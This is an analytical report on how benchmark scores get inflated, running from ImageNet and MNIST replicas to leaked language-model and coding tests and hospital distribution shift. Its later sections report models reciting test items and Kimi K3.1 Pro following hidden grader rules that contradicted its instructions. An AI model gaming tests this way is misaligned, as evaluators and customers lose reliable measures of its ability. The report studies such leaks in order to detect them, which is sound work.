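The probability of getting exactly eight ticks is 0.194 for a clear image and 0.121 for an unclear one. Among the old images, about 174 clear and 12 unclear ones get eight ticks, so 94% of this group is clear. Among the candidates, about 58 clear and 85 unclear ones do, so only 41% of this group is clear. Although both groups have the same observed selection frequency, a model that is right on 80% of clear images and 50% of unclear ones would score 78% on the old images and 62% on the candidates. Using 40 workers would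 reduce the problem but not remove it. Among images with 32 ticks, 98% of the old ones and 74% of the candidates would be clear.

Recht and colleagues had used the same readings to choose the images and to check the match, so their figures for the finished set could not reveal this bias. Engstrom and colleagues therefore had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency rose from 71% to 85.2% for the original images and from 73% to 80.7% for ImageNetV2, perhaps because they paid more and accepted only workers with good records. ImageNetV2 had been 2 points higher than the original and was now 4.5 points lower. The original readings also contain signs of the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' readings per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

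Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would do on ImageNetV2 if its selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Using the 40-worker readings uncorrected reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard correction for the remaining noise, reduced it to 4.6. Their most detailed method, which models the noise explicitly, gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from harder images, not inflation. This estimate depends on the new workers' readings. Engstrom and colleagues say the original readings are too few for a proper estimate, though they are consistent with a large correction.

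The remaining 3.6 points may include some tuning to the old test, but other causes could contribute. The correction does not account for the noise that arises because some workers tick more readily than others, whatever the image. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years, and the original images passed one filter when ImageNet was built and another when workers judged them again, while the new images passed only the later one. Both problems would make the new set harder than the correction allows for, so 3.6 points is better treated as a rough upper limit on the inflation from reuse than as an estimate of it.

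The corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, so newer models no longer appear to lose less than older ones. They don't lose more either, as they would if tuning had mattered more over time.

This correction does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, because two of the authors selected its images by eye, without selection frequencies. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a second rebuild of CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10.2, as coming from the same pool but with different annotators. *Deephys* (2023) finds many mislabelled or difficult images in CIFAR-10.2 and reports accuracy about 10% lower on it than on CIFAR-10. Part of the drop on CIFAR-10.2 may therefore come from less careful labelling.

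### Images with several correct labels

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributes models' lower scores on ImageNetV2 to the scoring rule. Many photographs show more than one object, but the usual measure accepts only one label, so a model that answers "desk" when the label is "keyboard" gets no credit. The paper counts more than one valid label for about 48% of ImageNetV2 images and 16% of those in the original test set. Under the usual rule, the 315 models tested scored 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original. The gap was 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct, and 0 to 6 on a measure of how well a model's top guesses cover all the valid labels.

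However, the two sets of labels came from different projects with different procedures. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) supplied the labels for ImageNetV2, and an earlier group supplied those for the original. If the ImageNetV2 annotators were more generous, models would get credit for more answers on that set, and the gap would narrow artificially. Another group labelled 1,000 images from each set and found several valid labels for 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images and 30.0% of the original ones, a much smaller difference than between the two projects' labels.

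Anzaku and colleagues conclude that models do "equally well or even better" on ImageNetV2 on average, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Only 78 of the 315 models had a gap of less than one point when any valid label counted, and only four did on the third measure. Their correction also can't simply be added to Engstrom and colleagues', because workers may be less likely to tick a cluttered image, so the two explanations could overlap.

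### The lost MNIST digits

These disputes arose because someone had to collect the new images years later. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, avoids this problem. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits from a collection held by NIST but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed them from the source images, which still existed. The exact steps for cropping, shrinking and centring the images were not known, so Yadav and Bottou adjusted their own version until its output closely matched the known training digits, then applied it to the missing ones.

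LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, got 0.82% of the official test digits wrong and 1.08% of the recovered ones, an increase of 0.26 percentage points, or about a third. The other classifiers that Yadav and Bottou tried also did slightly worse on the recovered digits, and the ranking was almost the same.

The agreement among classifiers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all scored on the same official test. If those 10,000 digits are a little easy, every classifier scores higher. The margin of error on LeNet-5's official score is 0.2 points, nearly as large as the difference. The official digits were also not a purely random sample of the 60,000. Almost half were consecutive images from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose digits were unusually clean. Reuse therefore explains at most a fraction of a point of the difference here, and perhaps none.

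Yadav and Bottou also explain why an old test can still rank classifiers reliably after their absolute scores have become unreliable. Suppose one classifier misses 200 of 10,000 digits and another misses 170, with 40 digits that only the first misses and 10 that only the second misses. The second classifier's lead remains statistically significant at 95% confidence even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's 2% error rate has grown to 0.5 points, more than the 0.3-point difference between the two. A developer can therefore keep using an old test to choose between models.

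### Kaggle's hidden scores

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* uses records from 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Rebecca Roelofs, one of its authors, had worked on ImageNetV2. In most contests, Kaggle randomly assigns each test item to either the public score or the hidden, private one. Apart from chance, the public score can therefore be higher only because the public items were reused.

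In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points. It was negative about as often as positive, as expected from chance. In the four contests with the most submissions, one of which had more than 35,000, the scores differed by only about one point even among the top tenth of entries. A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also finds that public and private scores generally rise together, though with considerable variance.

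Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. One had a split that was not random, three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items, and the fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. Some tests of recent AI systems are far smaller. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest of abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and then acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

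Kaggle also restricts how often entrants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely they see their scores. A developer that runs its own test faces neither limit, so the small effects found on Kaggle may understate the effect of unrestricted test reuse.

### What a replica keeps from the original

A replica test set can reveal gains that depend on the particular items in the old test, whether a model memorised them or its developer tuned to them. It also shows how much scores change when the filtering changes slightly. In the three-part breakdown, a replica is meant to measure the adaptivity gap while keeping the distribution gap small, which ImageNetV2 shows is hard even for careful researchers.

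A replica is much less useful for measuring how much a model gained from the original collectors' habits, because the replica's makers try to preserve them. The most common keyword for airplanes in CIFAR-10 is "stealth bomber", and Recht and colleagues kept the keyword proportions in CIFAR-10.1. A classifier that recognises airplanes partly by stealth aircraft's unusual outline gets the same help on both tests. GSM1k, the imitation of the math test GSM8K, has the same limitation for any stylistic habits its writers reproduced. A small drop on a replica is good evidence against heavy tuning or memorisation, but the same model could still lose many more points on a test whose makers chose their own sources, categories and labelling rules.

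## Fresh and private versions of language model tests

Leaked questions are a bigger problem for language models than they were for the image classifiers of the 2010s. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, where a benchmark's questions and answers may appear on many pages. Some testers have responded by writing new questions in the style of an old test. Others keep their questions private, or base them on code that was never public.

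### New problems in the style of GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues followed the example of ImageNetV2 when they built GSM1k in 2024. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems that took the same number of arithmetic steps to solve, and asked for new problems with that number of steps. They requested each number of steps in the same proportion as in GSM8K. Reviewers checked the new problems, and other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed that stage and 1,375 passed a final audit. They then discarded 170 to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

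The new GSM1k problems seem to be about as hard as the old GSM8K ones. In 15-minute sessions, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, a difference well within chance. Another 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models that old solve very few such problems.

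Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the frontier models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude models, lost little or nothing. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems, so for a model that is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. An 8-point drop is therefore too large to be luck, though a drop of 1 or 2 points may be.

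Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to GSM8K's test questions, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on. Models that assigned the questions higher probabilities also tended to have larger drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.6 (an r² of 0.36). This suggests that some test questions leaked into training data, but it doesn't prove it. The same writers produced GSM8K's training set, so a model that legitimately trained on that set would also assign higher probabilities to the test questions.

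The frontier models may have done equally well on both tests because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model whose score dropped could still have learned more than the answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

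By June 2024, the best models' reported scores on GSM8K were above 95%. A model that can solve 95% of new problems gains at most 5 percentage points by memorising the old ones. So a small gap between old and new problems on an easy test is weak evidence of whether the questions leaked, or of how much the same model might gain from leaks on a harder test.

### Coding tests and their repositories

Coding tests leave more room for such gains. SWE-bench, the best-known family, takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. A model gets a project's code from before a change and a description of the bug or missing feature, and has to write the change itself. Automatic tests that the model can't see check the result. For an open-source project, however, the programmers' own solution and tests are usually on the internet.

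OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 such tasks, in August 2024, and developers soon reported scores on it with nearly every new model. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that it had stopped using the benchmark after finding flawed tests and signs that models had trained on the tasks. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

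Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe a test built to resist leaks. They work at the data company Scale AI, which also produced GSM1k. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories (a repository is a project's stored code and its history), in three parts:

- The public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories.
- The held-back part has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale keeps these tasks private.
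- The commercial part has 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that belong to startups. Scale keeps the tasks and the code private but publishes scores.

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The licences discourage training on the code but don't prevent it, since anyone can still download it.

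Scale calls the 858 tasks its held-out set, but no repository supplies both public and held-back tasks, so the set is not a random split of one collection. Comparing each pair of parts isolates a different factor.

| Comparison | What the two parts share | What a lower score on the second part could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Public and held-back | Scale's procedure, open-source code | Leaks of the published tasks, tuning to them, differences between repositories |
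| Public and commercial | Scale's procedure | All of the above, familiarity with the public code, a different kind of software |
| Held-back and commercial | Scale's procedure, secret tasks | Familiarity with public code, a different kind of software, differences between repositories |

Comparing scores on the public and held-back tasks would be the cleanest way to measure how much publishing a test inflates scores. A model that has read the source code of open-source projects has that advantage on both parts, so the advantage largely cancels out. But neither the paper nor Scale's leaderboard gives a score on the held-back part. Deng and colleagues are saving it to check for overfitting later, and Scale Labs states on its leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, that it will not publish those results on its public leaderboards.

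Comparing any two of the three parts cannot reveal score gains that come from Scale's own habits, because Scale chose the tasks, rewrote the descriptions and checked the tests for all of them.

### Comparing the public and commercial scores

The published comparison between the public and commercial parts is easy to misread because the harness changed. In the revised paper's main results, Claude Sonnet 4 solves 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the commercial ones, a gap of 33.6 points. The same paper also contains older public scores, from runs that ended after 50 turns (rounds of action by the model) or $2 of computing cost, in which Sonnet 4 scored 17.6%. About 25 of the 33.6 points therefore come from the change in harness, not from the move to private code.

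The commercial scores are more comparable to the older public scores than to the newer ones. Scale AI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), gave the same commercial scores for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 as the revised paper, so Scale seems to have rerun only the public part. It is still uncertain whether the older public runs and the commercial runs used the same conditions, because the paper gives no cost limit for the commercial runs. The conditions of the newer public runs are also unclear. For the same scores, the paper gives a limit of 50 turns, while the leaderboard gives a limit of 250 turns and no cost limit.

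| Model | Public, capped runs | Commercial | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Every model in the table did worse on the commercial tasks, by 6 points on average. Deng and colleagues used models available on September 18, 2025, the day before Scale announced the benchmark, so none of them can have trained on the published tasks or been tuned to them. The models may still have trained on the open-source code, including the programmers' real fixes, which would inflate the public scores. The commercial tasks may also be harder.

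The differences could also be due to chance. If all tasks were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points for the GPT-5 and Claude models, and only the two GPT-5 results and Sonnet 4's would clearly be more than chance. But the tasks come from a few repositories that differ greatly in difficulty. Every model solved less than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while certain models solved more than half in others. If a model's success rates on different repositories had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for comparing 11 repositories with 18 others would be about 11 points, which is larger than any difference in the table. The agreement between models does little to rule out chance, because they were all tested on the same repositories.

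Scale AI concluded that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. The scores support using private code to predict performance on private code, but they don't show that the public scores were inflated by 6 points or any other specific amount.

Public scores have since risen a great deal. In October 2026, the top two on Scale Labs' leaderboard were 61.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and 59.1% for GPT-5.4. Scale ran both models with a different control program, mini-swe-agent, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones. The best score with the original program was 45.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5.

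### Broken tasks

OpenAI then audited the test it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 possibly faulty tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall and withdrew its recommendation.

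Many of the faults cause correct solutions to fail. In one task, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests required things that the instructions never mentioned. Some faults let incomplete solutions pass because the test checks too little.

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this 57-point increase is due to the harness. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium effort in a capped run. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% in the capped run and 41.8% in the newer one.

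The 80.3% is also suspiciously high for a test with so many broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers', about 8 or 14 points lower. Passing every task whose tests check too little would add only 4.1 points by the agents' count or 9.4 by the engineers'. The best model must therefore also have passed at least about 4% or 5% of the benchmark in tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading, and more if it failed any sound tasks.

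A model can meet an unstated requirement legitimately, since a good programmer can sometimes guess one from the surrounding code. It may also have seen the real solution or the tests. The audit doesn't determine which happened, but a model that often meets requirements neither stated nor implied by the code has probably seen the answers.

The audit adds another explanation for the gap between public and commercial scores, which is that more of the commercial tasks may be broken. OpenAI gives no figures for broken tasks in the commercial part. Suppose a model can solve 25% of sound tasks and no broken ones. If 30% of the public tasks and 50% of the commercial ones were broken, it would score 17.5% and 12.5%, a gap of 5 points with no inflation. Outsiders would have a harder time finding faults in the commercial part, because only Scale and its partners can see the code.

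Keeping a test secret protects it from leaks but also hides its mistakes. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, test makers would publish audit and leakage-check results, list the tests' hidden requirements, and report a second score on any cleaned-up subset. A company could do much of this for private tasks without releasing them, though readers would have to trust its account.

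### Newer tests with newer tasks

For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), working engineers wrote 100 new change requests for open-source projects instead of taking them from the projects' histories, so no public fix existed to copy. Pigott released 24 of the tasks with their graders and held back the other 76. Before using a task, he checked that its reference solution received full marks and that the unchanged code received none. For nearly half of the tasks, he also tested the grader on other solutions, including lazy ones and ones designed to fool it.

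The 100 tasks come from 87 projects, so a few unusual repositories can't dominate the result as they can in SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. However, Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models, so those models score lower than they would on a random selection of engineers' requests. If someone compared these scores with those on a less selective test, the difference would look like inflation.

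If developers start to train on the 24 released tasks, their models' scores on those tasks should rise above their scores on the other 76. Comparing the two scores would detect only large effects, because with so few public tasks the margin of error could be as much as 23 points.

Small numbers of tasks are a bigger problem for tests on private code, which is expensive to obtain. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from codebases that the company licensed from real businesses, such as correcting a billing system or moving customers to a new one. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. Specific Labs scored 640 attempts, but on only ten tasks, each of which eight systems attempted eight times. Repeated attempts show how reliably a system solves those tasks, but not how well it would do on others. As an estimate of performance on other tasks, the 38.8% could have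 a margin of error as large as 30 points.

Some companies replace their own tests when models get too good at them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives six models' scores on an older and a newer version of its coding test. Both are graded by whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code change.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
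| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

Cognition deliberately made the new version harder. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code and 67% more files on average, and the grading is stricter. The average fall of 18 points therefore doesn't measure score inflation, and the differences between the models are more interesting. On the difficulty curve that Recht and colleagues used for image classifiers, an increase in difficulty that lowers Opus 5.5 from 54.6% to 45.5% would lower a model at 50% to about 41%. SWE-2 scored 17 points below that.

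One explanation is that some developers had tuned their models to the kind of task in the older version. Another is that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are better at large, thorough changes, which the older version rarely required. In that case, the older scores were accurate for smaller tasks. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by writing new tasks that follow the older version's specifications, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8K, and running the same six models on them.

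### Models that recite the test

Testers can also look for leaks directly, without comparing scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), from researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, covers four downloadable base models from Chinese companies. A base model is a language model before any fine-tuning, and it continues whatever text it gets. The researchers gave each model several solved examples from a benchmark and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered.

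After answering a question, some models wrote out others from the same test, with the correct answers. In one run, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, answered a question from OpenBookQA, a science test, and then produced 15 more. Fourteen of them exactly matched real test questions and appeared in the same order as in the test. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, ERNIE reproduced the misspelling "examble". Scattered quotations on web pages would be unlikely to preserve the order of the questions, so the model had probably trained on a copy of the whole test.

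The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if a model reproduced the entire question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one generated item. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but a paraphrase or an equivalent answer didn't count. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked didn't count. For GSM8K, the full question and the final number were enough. Items already in the model's input were excluded.

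By this rule, 96.3% of HumanEval counted as leaked for ERNIE, as did 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA, a difficult science test. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, the HumanEval figure was 73.8%. For the base models from DeepSeek and Tencent, it was 9.1% and 6.7%, and almost nothing counted as leaked on most of the 20 benchmarks.

A match is strong evidence of a leak, except, the researchers point out, on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often work out the other. All four models showed apparent leaks on between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, including the two that showed almost none on other tests.

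A lack of matches is much weaker evidence, because a model may have trained on a question without reciting it word for word. HumanEval+ uses the same coding problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE leaked only 6.1% of HumanEval+ by the strict rule, though it had clearly trained on the problems.

### Marking leaked items wrong

To estimate how much the leaks matter, the researchers recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. Leaked items still count toward the total, so a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly gets 60% if 30 of those 90 were leaked.

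| Base model | Average over 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last, and Tencent's model rises from third to first. The losses of the two cleaner models are probably overstated. If the averages are plain means, DeepSeek's matches outside WinoGrande can explain at most 1.1 points of its loss, so the calculation must include the WinoGrande matches, even though the researchers don't regard them as leaks.

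The larger problem is that a model might have answered a leaked question correctly without the leak. ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the lower figure counts only correct answers to the 19.9% of questions that didn't match. ERNIE got about 86% of those questions right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the unmatched questions were clean and as difficult as the leaked ones, ERNIE would score about 86% on the whole test without any leaks, so the leaks would have inflated its score by about 5 points rather than 74.

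On OpenBookQA, by the same calculation, ERNIE correctly answered about 97% of the unmatched questions and 99% of the leaked ones, although its Anti-Hack score is 14.2%. The calculation is nearly useless on HumanEval because only six of the 164 problems remain.

These estimates may be too generous to ERNIE, because some of the unmatched questions probably leaked as well, which would inflate the accuracy on them too. The true inflation on GSM8K could be well above 5 points. The Anti-Hack score is therefore best read as a pessimistic figure, and the change in ranking as a reason to distrust ERNIE's lead rather than as proof that it is the weakest of the four. Newly written problems, like those in GSM1k, would give a better estimate if the model had not trained on them too.

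### Tuning to a test without seeing it

A developer can raise a benchmark score without leaked questions by training on thousands of similar tasks, copying the test's answer format or learning what its grader tends to reward. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only when the test items themselves enter the training data.

A replica such as GSM1k exposes leaked test questions, but a model tuned to the original test's style would keep much of its advantage on the replica. It would lose that advantage only on a test with a different format or grader. The advantage reflects a real skill that is useful to a customer whose work resembles the benchmark, but it inflates the score as a measure of general programming ability.

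MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests whether models can cope with small changes to familiar coding tasks. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Lo and Lo took 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many models' scores fell sharply.

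The researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR repeated the comparison with two models on the same harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers interpret these drops as a sign of overfitting to the original benchmark.

Harder tasks could also explain the drops. An extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, and a hurried change to a test can make it faulty. The repeat didn't include a reference group, such as human programmers or a model older than DeepSWE, to measure the added difficulty. The similar drops in the two models fit either explanation. And if the models did have an advantage on the original tasks, the comparison can't show whether those tasks had leaked or the models had trained on similar ones, because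 a small change could make a model fail in both cases.

### Rules that nobody gave the model

Stronger evidence of leaks in coding tests comes from what models write while they work. In their report of November 3, 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker studied Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer and hidden tests check the result. They found that in 23.3% of its attempts, the model mentioned grading rules that existed only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. The previous version, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro continued to follow the old rule.

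Researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR ran a similar experiment with one attempt per task. Across 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 and Kimi K3 in 1. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 60 times. The researchers also wrote the beginning of each model's reasoning so that it started to list the instructions it had received. Kimi K3.1 Pro then listed hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 for 6.

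One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact range of notes allowed for each of the four voices, though the instructions didn't include them. Music textbooks give typical ranges for choirs, so a well-informed guess might come close. An AI judge also counted the matches, and the researchers call its findings "candidates". The older model's results give some idea of how often guesses or the judge's mistakes produce a false match, but a more capable model may also guess better. The edited tasks are more convincing because a model that merely guesses well should drop its guess when the instructions contradict it.

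This doesn't show how many points Kimi K3.1 Pro gained from the hidden rules. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reported in *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Moonshot's own figure for the model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 65.7%, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The model mentioned hidden rules while solving 14.3% of the tasks. Without the rules, it might have failed all of those tasks, which would more than account for its 7.5-point lead, or it might have solved them anyway. It may also have used rules without mentioning them.

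The testing firm Artificial Analysis also ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 on the model and got 67%, slightly more than Moonshot did. An outside run can show that a developer misreported a score or used an unusually favourable harness, but it can't detect a leak, because leaked rules would help the model no matter who runs the test.

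## Models tested at places that supplied no training data

Leaked questions have almost no effect when a model is tested at a new hospital, because the developer never had those patients' records. A lower score there must have another cause. The new cases may be harder, the new site may label them by different rules, or the model may have relied on features specific to the places that supplied its training data.

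### Tissue slides from five hospitals

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets for studying differences between training and test data. In most of them, the test items come from places, people or periods absent from the training data.

The hospital dataset has 50 slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 small squares, and a model has to decide whether the centre of each square contains tumour. They trained on 302,436 squares from three hospitals and held back another 33,560 from the same slides. They used the fourth hospital's squares to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and the fifth's for the final test. Half the squares in each part contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

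Over ten training runs, average accuracy was 93.2% on the held-out squares, 84.9% at the fourth hospital (8.3 points lower) and 70.3% at the fifth (22.9 points lower). Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for the final test because its slides looked the most distinctive, so the drop at a typical new hospital would probably be smaller than 22.9 points. The 93.2% is also inflated, because the model had trained on other squares from the same 30 slides.

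The fifth hospital's tissue might simply be harder to read. Koh and colleagues give a similar example from another of their datasets, in which a model finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to separate even for a model trained there.

To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, the researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The test squares were the same before and after the change, so their difficulty cannot explain the 11.9-point improvement. The amount of training data cannot explain it either, because it grew by less than 2%.

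Unfamiliarity with the hospital thus accounts for at least 11.9 points of the 22.2-point gap between the held-out score and the score on the nine slides, or a little over half. The other 10.3 points could come from harder tissue, from shared slides raising the 93.2% score, or from the limits of what a model can learn about a hospital from one slide. These shares are rough because scores varied between training runs, which gives the 11.9 points a margin of error of about 7.

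Koh and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on four other datasets.

| Task | What is new in the test | Score without training data from there | Score with some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours | A hospital | 71.0% | 82.9% |
| Recognising genetic treatments in images of cells | Laboratory batches | 29.9% | 39.8% |
| Finding wheat heads | Countries | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Classifying land use from satellites (worst region) | Later years | 32.3% | 48.6% |
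| Estimating wealth from satellites (correlation) | Countries | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In every case, the model did much better on the same test once its training data included the new place or period. This is some of the best evidence that shared collection raises scores, but Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops. They left out others, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations and one on rating Yelp reviews by different users, because the change made little difference.

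### Wildlife cameras

The wildlife dataset contains 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-triggered cameras in several countries. The model has to name the animal in each photograph or report that the frame is empty. About a third of the frames are empty. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to choosing settings and 48 to the final test. They also held back photographs that the training cameras took on other days.

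Koh and colleagues used macro F1 as their main measure. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct with the share of the species' photographs that the model identifies. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so a rarely photographed species counts as much as the ocellated turkey, the most common animal in the dataset. The model scored 47.0 at cameras used in training and 31.0 at the 48 new ones. Each camera has a fixed background and certain animals that pass it regularly, and they suspect that the model learned to associate species with locations.

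Plain accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on whether rare species count as much as common ones. It also depends on which cameras are new. Accuracy at the 32 cameras used for choosing settings was 62.7%, lower than at the other 48, but macro F1 was higher (37.4), partly because the two groups photographed different mixes of animals and empty frames.

Koh and colleagues did not test whether adding photographs from the new cameras to the training data would restore the score. They reasoned that random assignment should make the old and new cameras about equally hard, and that a 16-point gap was too large to vanish in such a test. That is plausible with this many cameras, but the differences between the two new groups leave the exact size of the effect uncertain.

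### When accuracy follows a line

Held-out scores can be too high and still rank models correctly. *Accuracy on the Line* plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on unfamiliar data and found that the points often lay close to a line, as they had for the rebuilt image tests. The pattern held for the wildlife cameras and for satellite images, and across different network designs, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

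A developer can use such a line to predict a model's accuracy at a new place, but someone must first test several other models there to locate the line. The line also doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to inflation.

The relationship was weaker for the hospital slides and for some sets of artificially altered photographs. On the slides, even models that differed only in the random elements of training performed very differently at the fifth hospital, where their accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Koh and colleagues found that some of these models did well everywhere, but nobody could reliably pick them out from their scores on the training and validation data.

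*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends the claim to how often two models give the same answer, which a tester can count without knowing the right answers. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow one too, so a hospital could estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled slides. The estimate is less reliable when accuracy follows the line less closely.

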